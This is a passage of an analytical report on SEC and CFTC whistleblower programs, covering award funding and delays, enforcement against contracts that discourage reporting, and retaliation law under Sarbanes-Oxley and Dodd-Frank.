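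In the National Law Review, whistleblower lawyers criticized the SEC for refusing to pay someone who had told it about a defendant's hidden assets. They argued that such refusals discourage people from helping the agency recover money for victims. The SEC can point to the wording of the law, which rewards information that leads to a successful enforcement action, while finding assets usually comes afterward. But the refusal is hard to defend as policy, because every other informant's award depends on the SEC finding the money.

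### Secrecy and repeat lawyers

Before the SEC publishes an order granting or denying an award, it normally removes the percentage, the name of the case and anything else that might identify the whistleblower. This protects whistleblowers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the SEC treats similar whistleblowers alike.

The SEC's FY2024 report gave the number of people who had applied for awards, the share of recipients who were insiders and how often the agency had applied the 30 percent presumption. The FY2025 report omitted all of these figures. Confidentiality does not justify the omission, since none of them could have exposed anyone. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026) said the agency made almost no effort to promote the FY2025 report, and Smoak found the FY2026 report similarly short on detail.

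Secrecy also makes it harder to examine the lawyers who represent whistleblowers. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), the legal scholar Alexander Platt argued that a small group of lawyers who repeatedly bring cases to the SEC, some of them former SEC officials, obtain a disproportionate share of the awards for their clients. He worried that the agency relies on these private lawyers to sort good tips from bad with little public oversight. The program's rules also bring lawyers business, because informants who want to stay anonymous must have one.

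The staff moves Platt describes are easy to confirm. McKessy joined Phillips & Cohen, which represents whistleblowers, and Jane Norberg, another former head of the office, became a partner at Arnold & Porter. But a high success rate for their clients would not prove favoritism. Lawyers who are paid only if they win turn away weak cases, and experienced lawyers are better at recognizing those cases and know what evidence investigators need. A fair test would compare tips of similar quality from informants with and without well-connected lawyers, which would require the SEC's confidential files.

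Several groups of SEC lawyers review each award, and any commissioner can ask for another look, so favoritism would be difficult at that stage. It would be easier at the beginning, when staff choose which of thousands of tips deserve attention and a call from a former colleague might sway them. The extra attention may be partly deserved, because a lawyer with a reputation to protect has a reason not to waste the SEC's time. But an employee like Dana with good evidence and no such lawyer is still at a disadvantage.

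## The CFTC award program and its funding

The CFTC pays whistleblowers on almost the same terms as the SEC, but from a much smaller fund. CFTC whistleblowers can challenge the size of an award in court, which SEC whistleblowers generally cannot do.

Unlike the SEC, the CFTC also considers whether an oversized award might create bad incentives, according to its *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026), a proposal to change how the agency sets small awards. In 2025 the CFTC moved its whistleblower office from the enforcement division to the general counsel's office because the whistleblower office's job is to judge claims. Four of the CFTC's five commissioner seats were vacant in December 2025, according to the CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), so only one person could request a review of a proposed award.

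### What goes into the fund

The Customer Protection Fund pays for awards, the whistleblower office and the CFTC's campaigns to teach the public about fraud. Its money comes mainly from sanctions. When the CFTC collects an eligible sanction, it deposits the full amount, however large, if the fund holds $100 million or less, and nothing if the fund holds more.

The CFTC subtracts an award from the fund's available balance only when it signs the award order, so pending claims do not reduce the balance, however likely they are to succeed. The CFTC may therefore expect to owe a whistleblower $200 million and still be unable to deposit the sanctions from that person's case in the fund. It can also owe a whistleblower up to 30 percent of what another authority collected because of the same information, although that money never reaches the CFTC.

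Suppose the fund starts with $110 million, earns no interest and has no running costs. In year 1 the CFTC collects $800 million and then grants $15 million in awards. In year 2 it collects two sanctions, of $90 million and $400 million, and then grants one $200 million award. In year 3 it collects $30 million and then grants $25 million in awards. The table shows the fund's balance, in millions of dollars, for each possible order of the year 2 sanctions.

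| | $90 million arrives first | $400 million arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 110 | 110 |
| Year 1, after collecting $800 million | 110 | 110 |
| Year 1, after awards | 95 | 95 |
| Year 2, after the first sanction | 185 | 495 |
| Year 2, after the second sanction | 185 | 495 |
| Year 2, after the $200 million award | 0, with 15 unpaid | 295 |
| Year 3, after collecting $30 million | 15, with the debt paid | 295 |
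| Year 3, after awards | 0, with 10 unpaid | 270 |

None of the $800 million goes into the fund, because the balance is already $10 million over the limit when the CFTC collects it. If the smaller sanction comes first in year 2, it pushes the balance back over the limit, and the $400 million can't be deposited. The fund then ends year 3 in debt, even though the CFTC has collected $1.32 billion and granted only $240 million in awards. If the $400 million comes first, the fund ends year 3 with $270 million. The CFTC Office of Inspector General noted that a fund in this position can appear to be hoarding money.

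If the fund cannot cover an award, the law requires the CFTC to add an amount equal to the unpaid part from further sanctions. The informant eventually gets her money, but only after the CFTC collects those sanctions. In the meantime, the CFTC must pay awards before running costs, so an empty fund would leave it unable to pay the staff who process other claims.

### The 2021 award and the expense account

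In October 2021 the CFTC awarded nearly $200 million to one whistleblower, in a case the press took to be about a manipulated benchmark. Congress had passed a law on July 6 that year to keep the program running if awards emptied the fund. The law let the CFTC move up to $10 million from the fund into a separate account, to be spent only on the expenses of the whistleblower office and customer education.

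By June 8, 2022, the fund had fallen to $51.1 million. The CFTC then received an eligible payment of $242.8 million and deposited all of it in the fund, according to the agency's accounts for FY2024. It could not have deposited any of the payment if the balance had been $49 million higher that day. The deposit raised the balance to about $294 million, well above the limit, so the CFTC could not add any more sanctions to the fund for at least the next two years.

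The fund shrank slowly after that. In FY2024 it earned $14.2 million in interest, while the CFTC committed or paid $42.6 million for awards, $3.6 million for running the whistleblower program and $2.6 million for customer education. The balance was $226.1 million at the end of that fiscal year and $212.7 million on September 30, 2025.

Official documents give different dates for the end of the expense account. According to the FY2024 accounts, the CFTC returned the remaining $8.9 million to the main fund in October 2024, but the CFTC Office of Inspector General gives September 30, 2025, as the expiry date. Both could be right if Congress renewed the account in between. In December 2025 the office listed the expiry among the agency's five most serious management challenges. It warned that even the possibility of a shutdown might drive staff away, and that restarting the program could take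 a long time.

### The program's record up to 2025

The CFTC receives far fewer tips than the SEC. The table uses figures from the CFTC's 2026 proposal and separately counts each person who shares an award.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Award applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2017 | 1,393 | 246 | 4 |
| 2018 | 760 | 120 | 5 |
| 2019 | 455 | 117 | 5 |
| 2020 | 1,030 | 140 | 16 |
| 2021 | 961 | 140 | 6 |
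| 2022 | 1,506 | 152 | 10 |
| 2023 | 1,530 | 301 | 7 |
| 2024 | 1,744 | 317 | 15 |
| 2025 | 1,697 | 203 | 3 |

A CFTC tip seems more likely to earn an award than an SEC tip. If awards come about six years after the tip, the 57 awards from FY2020 to FY2025 came from a pool of roughly 2,400 tips, a rate of 2.4 percent, compared with about 1 percent at the SEC. The comparison is rough, partly because several people can receive awards in one CFTC case.

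By the end of FY2025 the CFTC had awarded whistleblowers about $390 million in cases with about $3.2 billion in sanctions. That is about 12 percent of the sanctions, though the authorities may never have collected some of them. In FY2024 the CFTC awarded $42 million, or 26 percent of the roughly $162 million collected in the relevant cases.

Most awards are small. Of the 73 that the CFTC granted through December 2025, 52 were for $2 million or less, and these averaged about $300,000. Two awards of more than $25 million made up 56 percent of the total amount awarded.

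In FY2024, the CFTC awarded more than $8 million to an insider who had been involved in the misconduct and gave investigators direct evidence of their own intent. It reduced the award because of the insider's involvement. Several of Barclays' traders and submitters could have offered similar evidence about LIBOR. Another FY2024 award, of about $1.25 million, was the first to a compliance officer, who became eligible because the employer had failed to act for 120 days after an internal report. A third, of more than $4.5 million, went to someone outside the company who was the only person to come forward voluntarily, although others knew about or suspected the misconduct.

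The CFTC considers the program a success and notes that about 42 percent of its enforcement actions in FY2024 involved whistleblowers, though it might have brought some of those cases anyway. Most tips in 2024 concerned digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, and some award recipients were victims of fraud, so the program's results are only partly evidence about employees who report their own employer.

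In FY2025 the CFTC awarded only about $4.6 million, in three awards under two final orders.

### The awards of 2026 and what was left

Awards rose sharply the next year. The CFTC granted more than $1.8 million to two people in December 2025 (Wilmoth, *CFTC Awards More Than $1.8 Million to Two Whistleblowers*, 2025). On June 1, 2026, it announced more than $8 million for five people who had helped it recover money for defrauded investors (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Awards Five Whistleblowers $8 Million for Enforcement Tips*, 2026). Between July and September, it granted ten awards worth more than $150 million (Newsroom America). Those ten awards equaled about 70 percent of the fund's balance at the start of the fiscal year.

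The 14 awards of November 2026 averaged about $800,000 and went to people whose help was especially useful. The director of the CFTC's whistleblower office, Raagnee Beri, said the recipients had stood out from "dozens of other witnesses" to the wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

Subtracting the announced awards from the last published balance gives a rough estimate of what remained.

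| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Balance on September 30, 2025 | 212.7 |
| Awards in December 2025 | −1.8 |
| Awards in June 2026 | −8 |
| Awards from July to September 2026 | −150 |
| Left at the end of FY2026 | about 53 |
| Awards in November 2026 | −11 |
| Left after the November awards | about 42 |

The fund's true balance could be much lower, because the CFTC announced each award as "more than" a round number. Claims Journal reports that awards since 2014 total more than $590 million, while the CFTC's own total through December 2025 was just over $395 million. This suggests the CFTC awarded about $195 million in 2026, roughly $26 million more than the sum of these announcements. Rounding, unannounced awards or extra payments on earlier awards could explain the gap. If the $195 million figure is right, the fund had only about $16 million left.

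Interest and running costs are probably too small to change this estimate much, but new sanctions could. The balance almost certainly fell below $100 million during the summer of 2026, after which any eligible sanction would have gone into the fund. A single large payment could have refilled it, as in June 2022. Without one, the fund could still cover several years of awards like those of FY2025, but not another award of even $50 million. The CFTC's annual report for FY2026 should show the actual balance.

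Supporters of the program had warned about this for years. In September 2024, when the fund held more than five times the amount of that year's awards, an article in the National Law Review described a funding crisis that required immediate action by Congress. This looked exaggerated at the time, but the 2026 awards showed how quickly a large balance can be spent. The fund could pay them largely because of the $242.8 million it had received four years earlier.

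### Ways to repair the funding

In July 2023, members of both parties introduced the CFTC Whistleblower Fund Improvement Act to provide a long-term solution. The bill had wide support among whistleblower advocates, according to Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Awards More Than $15 Million to Two Whistleblowers*. In June 2026, however, the CFTC still described the $100 million limit as the law.

The simplest fix would be to raise the limit to $300 million, the same as the SEC's. In the invented example, the $800 million from year 1 would then have gone into the fund, which could have paid every award. But the higher limit would still not be tied to what the CFTC is likely to owe, so the fund could hold far too much money in some years and too little in others.

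The CFTC Office of Inspector General suggested funding the program according to its expected needs, based on pending claims. This addresses the actual fault in the rule, though it depends on how well the CFTC can predict awards. Showing a large deposit for one pending claim in the fund's accounts might also reveal that a whistleblower had contributed to a particular case. The CFTC could reduce that risk by publishing only a combined figure for all claims.

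A permanent expense account, a more modest change, would not help pay a large award, but it would let staff keep processing other claims while the recipient waited for payment. At FY2024's rate of spending, $10 million would cover the whistleblower program and customer education for about 19 months.

### Delay and the 30 percent presumption

Since 2012, successful claimants have waited an average of more than two and a half years between the application deadline and the final order, in addition to the time the CFTC needs to investigate and win the case. A Senate bill introduced in 2019 would have set a general one-year deadline for decisions.

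The CFTC blames part of the delay on arguments over award percentages. To decide how much an informant helped, its staff may have to read hundreds of pages of investigative records, even when the maximum award would be small. Officials then discuss which figure between 10 and 30 percent is consistent with earlier awards. An informant who gets less than the maximum can ask them to reconsider, which takes more time.

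On September 11, 2026, the CFTC announced that it had adopted the SEC's 30 percent presumption for awards of $5 million or less, according to *CFTC Adopts 30% Presumption for Whistleblower Awards Under $5M* (Smoak, 2026). Under the June proposal, staff no longer need to weigh the importance of the information or exactly how much the informant helped in these cases. They still check that the informant meets the SEC's conditions. If several people share a small award, the total is 30 percent as long as at least one of them qualifies for the presumption, and those who qualify receive a larger share.

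The CFTC estimated that the presumption would have raised payments by less than $4 million in total since 2014. Through December 2025, awards of $5 million or less made up 82 percent of all awards but only about 10 percent of the money. The CFTC also considered a limit of $15 million, which would have covered about 94 percent of awards and 32 percent of the money.

It is less clear whether the change will shorten the wait much. In FY2024 the CFTC granted 15 applications and denied 274, and the presumption does not speed up denials. For successful applications, staff must still work out whether the informant's tip contributed to the case. The CFTC considered hiring more staff for the whistleblower office but preferred to make the existing staff more efficient. That choice would be more convincing if the CFTC had published how much of the delay comes from setting award percentages.

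The CFTC relied partly on the SEC's experience. After the SEC adopted its presumption, the share of its small cases that received the maximum award rose from 46 to 89 percent, and the SEC reported that it was processing claims faster. The increase shows that informants received higher percentages, but it doesn't show whether they received them sooner.

For many informants, the higher percentage will matter more than faster payment. If an informant discounts future money at 5 percent a year, waiting two and a half years reduces the value of her award by about 11 percent, while raising her share from 20 to 30 percent increases the award by half. But the CFTC found that only about 30 percent of past cases with small awards would have produced a larger payment under the new rule. Delay also harms informants in ways that a discount rate doesn't capture, particularly those who have lost their jobs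 and need the money now.

The CFTC hopes that the time it saves on small claims will let it decide large ones sooner. If it succeeds, large awards will come due sooner, and the CFTC will have less time to collect the sanctions needed to pay them.

The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists an independent audit of how the agency handles tips, investigations and award decisions, and whether it manages the program's resources effectively. The auditors can examine confidential files, so they could establish where the delays arise. The audit was unfinished at the end of March 2026, when the office had an audit staff of two.

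## Enforcement against agreements that discourage reporting to regulators

The SEC and the CFTC both have rules against contracts that discourage people from reporting to them, and the SEC has fined companies under its rule since 2015. Many of those companies had never forbidden anyone to contact the SEC, and the agency often had no evidence that anyone had kept quiet because of a contract.

### How a contract discourages reporting

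A typical clause bars the employee from disclosing confidential information outside the company without its written consent, unless a law or court order requires the disclosure. That exception doesn't help a whistleblower, who reports voluntarily. If Dana, the bank accountant, had signed this clause, its literal terms would require her to get the bank's permission before reporting it to regulators.

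A company can also discourage reporting without forbidding it, for example by requiring employees to tell the company about any contact with a regulator. Dana could then still go to the SEC, but she would lose her anonymity. Anonymity may protect her better than the right to sue after the bank has fired her.

Before making final payments, some companies require departing employees to declare that they have not complained to any government agency. In the earlier example, when Dana had documents proving that her managers knew, her expected award was $300,000 and her expected loss from retaliation was $200,000, so she could expect to gain $100,000 by reporting. Suppose the bank also owes her $150,000 in deferred bonuses and will pay only if she signs the declaration when she leaves. If she reports first and refuses to lie about it, she loses the bonuses, and reporting costs her $50,000 on balance.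 She could instead sign, collect the bonuses and then go to the SEC, because the declaration covers only the past. But the fraud would continue in the meantime, and the SEC might cut her award for the delay.

An employee who signs an award waiver can still report anything to regulators but gives up any payment for doing so. Dana would lose her $300,000 and have only a moral motive to report. A court might well refuse to enforce the waiver, but she would have to report without knowing whether it would.

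Companies can fix most of these clauses by adding an exception for reports to regulators. The engineering company KBR added a paragraph stating that employees may report possible violations to any government agency without getting the law department's permission or telling the company. The hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw later adopted an exception that also lets employees hand over confidential documents. Neither exception mentions whistleblower awards, so a company that has had employees waive them also needs to delete the waiver or state that employees may keep any award.

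### What the rules cover

Rule 21F-17 took effect on August 12, 2011, and applies to any "person" who impedes someone from communicating directly with SEC staff. The SEC has used it against both private and listed companies, over contracts with clients and consultants as well as employees. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the rule.

A company can break the rule without meaning to silence anyone. The SEC found that D. E. Shaw had violated it "willfully", which here requires only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

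KBR's new paragraph went further than the rule required because it also covers reports to the Justice Department, Congress and the agencies' inspectors general. Since 2017, the CFTC has had a very similarly worded rule that protects communication with its own staff about violations of derivatives law.

### The main cases

| Company | Date | Who signed | What they agreed to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
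| KBR | April 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations | Not to discuss the interview or its subject without the law department's consent | $130,000 |
| Monolith | 2023 | Departing employees | To give up awards | $225,000 |
| D. E. Shaw | September 2023 | New and departing employees | To keep information confidential, with no exception for voluntary reports; to declare that they had filed no complaint | $10 million |
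| J.P. Morgan Securities | January 2024 | Clients receiving credits or settlements | To keep the matter confidential, except when answering SEC inquiries | $18 million |
| Trafigura | June 2024 | Current and former employees | To keep information confidential, with no exception for regulators | Part of $55 million |
| Seven companies | September 2024 | Mostly departing employees | To give up awards | More than $3 million combined |
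| Foot Locker | May 2026 | Departing employees | To give up awards | $148,000 |

The CFTC brought the case against Trafigura, a commodity trading company, and the SEC brought the others.

Before interviewing witnesses about possible misconduct, KBR's investigators had them sign a confidentiality statement warning that unauthorized disclosure could lead to dismissal. The SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) acknowledges that the agency knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting and no attempt by KBR to enforce it. The SEC still fined the company, because a blanket ban on discussing an interview has a "potential chilling effect", as the SEC (2015) said when announcing the case. KBR also agreed to try to contact US employees who had signed the statement since August 2011 and tell them they did not need permission to talk to the government.

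The evidence against D. E. Shaw was stronger. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), the firm defined confidential information to include anything learned at work that could reasonably be expected to harm it if disclosed. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to sign releases stating that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. The signers included managing directors and people bound by non-compete agreements, who generally had more access to confidential information. Whether or not the firm intended it, the releases therefore covered the people likely to be most useful to the SEC.

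D. E. Shaw knew about the problem for years before it fixed it. In March 2017, after a series of SEC cases against other companies, it told all its employees by email that no agreement with the firm prevented them from contacting regulators. It also put similar language into its policies, which staff had to acknowledge every year. But it did not correct its employment agreements until 2019, or its releases until 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The email counts in the firm's favor, but an employee deciding whether to sign a release worth millions is likely to pay more attention to the release than to an old email.

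The SEC knew of only one former D. E. Shaw employee whom the confidentiality terms had "initially discouraged" from talking to its staff, but the agency will rarely learn of people whom a contract silences completely.

Agreements with customers can also discourage reporting. From March 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). PLI, a legal education organization, explains that the release let clients respond to SEC inquiries but limited what they could volunteer. Letting clients answer questions does little good if the SEC doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Bloomberg Tax's *JPMorgan's 'Eye-Opening' Penalty Signals SEC Whistleblower Focus* (2024) described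 the $18 million fine as the largest of its kind.

In another case involving client agreements, a brokerage and two investment advisers paid a combined $240,000. According to the law firm Troutman, some of their agreements required clients to affirm that they had not reported the dispute to any securities regulator and would not do so. That requirement is much closer to an outright ban on reporting than J.P. Morgan's release, yet the combined penalty was 75 times smaller. The SEC divided the penalty among the firms according to their size and finances.

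The seven companies the SEC penalized in September 2024 included the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion and the hospital operator Acadia Healthcare. Penalties ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life, a small nutrition company, to almost $1.4 million for Acadia. The SEC objected to the waivers even where the contract expressly allowed people to file a charge with a government agency, according to Publicnow (2024). Two of the cases were also the SEC's first to involve consulting agreements. These agreements allowed consultants to disclose information only when a law or a court required it.

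The case against Trafigura was the first in which the CFTC enforced its own rule against impeding informants. The $55 million penalty is a poor measure of what a company might pay for restrictive agreements alone, because the CFTC also accused Trafigura of trading on misappropriated information and manipulating a fuel oil benchmark. Those other charges make the case important for whistleblowers, since the agreements bound employees at a company where there was something to report.

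### Few cases since January 2025

By September 2023, the SEC had brought about 20 cases under Rule 21F-17, ten of them between the end of June 2016 and January 2017. It brought at least eight more in September 2024. That November, its acting enforcement director, Sanjay Wadhwa, pointed out the rising penalties in a speech, according to the National Law Review.

The SEC brought at least one such case in 2025, against the hedge fund manager Two Sigma in January. Two Sigma had required departing employees to declare that they had filed no complaints, but most of the case concerned its failure to fix weaknesses in its investment models. The next settlement, with Foot Locker on May 22, 2026, was the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). It appears to be the only one so far in 2026.

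Some decline was likely because companies have had years to correct their contracts, but that can't fully explain a fall from eight cases in one month to two in almost two years. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* had predicted that the SEC would retreat from aggressive enforcement while still bringing cases over clear restrictions, and the Foot Locker case fits that prediction. The SEC's whistleblower report for FY2025 doesn't mention the rule, although the agency brought the Two Sigma case that year.

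Foot Locker's penalty was also small. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) reports that about 148 departing employees signed the waiver between July 2020 and June 2024, so the penalty came to $1,000 per agreement. D. E. Shaw paid about $25,000 per release, though its fine also covered its employment agreements. Adjusted for inflation, Foot Locker's penalty was smaller than the one KBR paid 11 years earlier.

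If $1,000 per agreement becomes the standard fine, as Debevoise suggests it might, a company has little financial reason to check its contracts. One waiver that keeps an accountant from reporting a large fraud could save the company millions. Bad publicity and the cost of an investigation may deter the company more than the fine does.

### Fines without proof of silence

Since the KBR case, critics have objected that the SEC punishes companies for wording that may never have silenced anyone. KBR's chief executive, Stuart Bradie, said in a company statement that KBR had never prevented anyone from reporting to the SEC. An article on Mondaq argued that asking witnesses to keep an interview confidential is an ordinary precaution that protects the confidentiality of the company's legal advice and stops witnesses from influencing one another's memories. A commentator on JD Supra agreed with the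 lawyer Tom Gorman that the SEC could have published a report on the problem instead of imposing a fine.

The last of these criticisms is the most persuasive. KBR had used its form since before the rule existed, and a public report would have warned other companies just as well. The argument about precautions is weaker, because Rule 21F-17 already exempts legally privileged information, while KBR's statement also barred witnesses from discussing the subject of the interview. KBR fixed the statement by adding one paragraph, and could still ask witnesses not to discuss their accounts with each other.

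The SEC revived the dispute by fining Foot Locker. The agency again knew of nobody who had declined to report, and Foot Locker had begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it. The law firm Pillsbury noted no apparent fraud or harm to investors either. Some lawyers also complain that the agency has enforced the rule without always giving detailed guidance on which separation agreements are lawful, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Settles With Two Sigma for Supervisory Failures and Whistleblower Rule Violations*.

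The best argument for penalizing these contracts without proof that they silenced anyone is that such proof is nearly impossible to get. An employee who decides not to report because of her contract has no reason to tell the SEC. If the agency had to find such an employee before acting, the contracts that best deterred reporting would be the least likely to be penalized. The rule therefore prohibits attempts to deter reporting, much as a ban on bribing witnesses applies whether or not the witness takes the money. But without evidence of harm, nobody can tell how large a fine the harm deserves. That is a good reason to keep fines modest for a first offense by a company that corrects its contracts promptly, and to impose much larger ones when a company has known about the problem for six years.

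Others think the fines are too low. A commentary published by NYU on the D. E. Shaw case argued that the SEC should treat every silencing contract as a separate violation and fine the company either $510,962 or $1,116,140 for each. D. E. Shaw would have owed between $204 million and $446 million for its 400 releases. Foot Locker would have owed at least $76 million for a clause that is not known to have deterred anyone. Penalties that large would make companies check their contracts for such clauses, but they would be hard to defend as proportionate.

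### Did the SEC have the authority to make the rule?

The Dodd-Frank Act's provisions on awards and retaliation do not tell the SEC to regulate confidentiality agreements. The agency relies on its general power to make rules that carry out the whistleblower provisions, whose purpose, it says, is to encourage people to report. Critics can answer that Congress chose its methods of encouragement and did not include regulating these agreements. In *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, the lawyer Keith Bishop raised a related doubt, pointing out that the SEC's rule seems to apply to anyone, including people the agency does not otherwise regulate.

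Courts have had few chances to decide whether the SEC had the power to make the rule, because companies almost always settle. One exception was the SEC's case against Collector's Coffee, which had offered to return investors' money if they promised not to contact the authorities, and then sued two investors for breaking the promise. In 2020, a federal magistrate judge in New York rejected the company's argument that the SEC lacked that power. At the time, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so another court might now be more skeptical of the rule.

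The SEC's legal position is strongest against award waivers, because Congress ordered it to pay informants and a waiver directly defeats that order. A confidentiality statement like KBR's, which never mentioned the SEC, conflicts less directly with the statute. The CFTC has a stronger position than the SEC against both, because Congress specified in the law behind the CFTC's program that employees cannot waive their rights under it by agreement.

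### Do these contracts keep people quiet?

The SEC's cases show what companies wrote but little about how employees reacted. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr came closer to measuring this in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. They studied the effects of laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using nondisclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as sexual harassment. They compared employees' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor in industries where such agreements are common with those in industries where they are rare. After the laws took effect, employees in the industries that relied more on the agreements posted more negative information.

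This suggests that the agreements had been holding back criticism, including some that employees could probably have published safely all along. The comparison between industries also makes it less likely that wider public attention to harassment in those years was the only cause. But posting an anonymous review is a much smaller step than reporting to the SEC, and the laws were not about financial fraud. The study supports the SEC's assumption that broad contracts discourage people from speaking, though it can't show how many tips the agency loses because of them.

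The SEC could investigate that itself by comparing the number of tips it received about each company before and after the company corrected its contracts. D. E. Shaw and KBR each wrote to former employees or promised to contact people who had signed, so a rise in tips soon afterward would be informative. The numbers for any one company would be small, but the agency could combine more than 30 cases.

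The CFTC, which polices these clauses, has itself left out a statement of whistleblowers' rights that a 2012 law requires in federal agencies' nondisclosure policies, forms and agreements. In 2025, at the request of a member of Congress, the CFTC Office of Inspector General reviewed the agency's documents. It found that the forms in current use complied, but some settlement agreements from before April 2023 omitted the statement. The CFTC's websites also lacked it until the agency corrected them during the review.

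## Retaliation claims before agencies and courts

Rule 21F-17 bars Dana's bank from forbidding her to contact the SEC, but if the bank fires her, she needs a retaliation claim to get her job back. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects more kinds of reports, while the Dodd-Frank Act offers more back pay and lets employees sue directly in court. These differences decide many claims before anyone considers why the employer acted.

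### The two claims compared

| | Section 806 claim | Dodd-Frank retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring it | Employees of listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and contractors, and credit rating agencies | Employees of listed or private firms who have reported to the SEC |
| Who must have received the report | A supervisor, someone at the company with authority to investigate, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
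| Deadline | 180 days | Generally six years |
| Where it goes | OSHA, with a right to a Labor Department hearing; federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days | Federal court |
| What the employee must prove | That reporting was a contributing factor | The Act sets no special test, and courts have tended to use stricter ones from ordinary employment law |
| Employer's defense | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway | Usually a legitimate reason, which the employee must then rebut |
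| Remedies | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal costs and other losses | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs |
| Arbitration agreement signed before the dispute | Not enforceable | Generally enforceable |

Section 806 remedies can be better than those under Dodd-Frank. The article *SEC whistleblower retaliation* notes that Dodd-Frank excludes special damages, which under Section 806 can include compensation for distress. If Dana earns $120,000 a year and finds an equally good job within a month, doubling her back pay gains her only $10,000. Compensation for the distress of a year of harassment before her dismissal could easily be worth more.

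Many financial firms require new employees to agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides any dispute with no jury and usually no public record. In 2010 Congress exempted Section 806 claims from these agreements but did not exempt the new Dodd-Frank claim. In 2019 a federal appeals court sent Erin Daly's Dodd-Frank claim against Citigroup to arbitration and dismissed her Section 806 claim because she had not first taken it through the Labor Department properly.

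### How the burden of proof works

Suppose Dana tells the compliance department about the bad loans in March. In May the bank cuts three of its 20 accountants, choosing those with the lowest scores out of 100 from their managers. Dana is third from the bottom with 61, and the accountant just above her has 64. Her manager, who knew about her complaint, took five points off her score for "going over people's heads".

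Under Section 806, Dana has to show that each of four things is more likely than not: she made a protected report, the bank knew about it, the bank dismissed her, and the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The five-point deduction should be enough to show the fourth. She doesn't have to prove that her manager hated her or that the bank invented the job cuts.

The bank can still win if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Here it can't, because without the deduction she would have scored 66 and kept her job. Suppose instead that her score of 61 included a deduction of only two points. Without it she would have scored 63, still below her colleague's 64, and lost her job. The bank would win, even though her manager had marked her down for reporting.

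Employers rarely have a score sheet to justify a dismissal. If jurors think there is a 65 percent chance that the bank would have dismissed Dana anyway, the bank would meet the usual civil standard of more than 50 percent. The "clear and convincing" standard it must meet here has no official percentage, but if the jurors take it to mean about 75 percent, the bank loses. The rule therefore favors the employee in close cases, where the employer usually holds most of the evidence.

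Congress first used this test in 1989 to protect federal civil servants, and later copied it into laws covering airlines and other industries where it thought public safety or welfare depended on whistleblowers. In *Murray v. UBS*, the Supreme Court said Congress deliberately made the test easier on employees than most tests in employment law.

### Lawson: who counts as an employee

Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies in the Fidelity group that provided services to its mutual funds. Each raised concerns about accounting or SEC filings and was then punished at work, according to JD Supra's *Lawson v. FMR*. They complained to OSHA, waited 180 days without a decision, and sued.

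Their employers, known together as FMR, argued that Section 806 protected only the employees of listed companies. The funds were listed companies but had no employees, which Justia's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) describes as common in the industry, so FMR's reading would have protected nobody who did the funds' work.

The Supreme Court ruled against FMR on March 4, 2014, by six votes to three (SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014)). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a contractor "may not retaliate against its own employee" for protected whistleblowing (Hamilton and Waltemath, *SOX whistleblower provision extends to public company's private contractors*). According to the ABA Journal, she said the law would otherwise leave out "legions of accountants and lawyers" who do outside work for listed companies. Congress had those people in mind when it passed the law in 2002, because staff at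 Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also faced retaliation.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling had no obvious limit, and wrote that a babysitter might now sue a parent who worked for a listed company. That example is far-fetched, but the majority did not decide how far the protection extends, because people who help run mutual funds were clearly covered. An employee of a private firm with no listed clients still has no Section 806 claim.

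### Digital Realty: who must hear the report

Paul Somers managed property portfolios at Digital Realty, a listed company that owns data centers, from 2010 to 2014. He said the company fired him for reporting internally that his supervisor had hidden major cost overruns, eliminated internal controls and made unsubstantiated payments to friends, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018). He had not reported this to the SEC. He had also not pursued a Section 806 claim at the Labor Department, so he depended on the Dodd-Frank Act.

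The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. But its ban on retaliation also covers disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including reports to a supervisor. The SEC had tried to reconcile the two passages with separate definitions that required a report to the SEC for an award, but not for protection against retaliation (Midpage's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). Appeals courts had disagreed about whether the SEC could do this.

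All nine justices ruled against Somers on February 21, 2018 (SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018)). Ginsburg wrote that the program's "core objective" was to get people to tell the SEC (Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018)). Under this reading, the longer list still protects someone who has told both the SEC and her boss and whose boss fires her for the internal report, even if he never learns that she told the SEC.

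The table shows how the ruling would apply to Dana if the bank fired her for complaining to compliance and she spent two years out of work.

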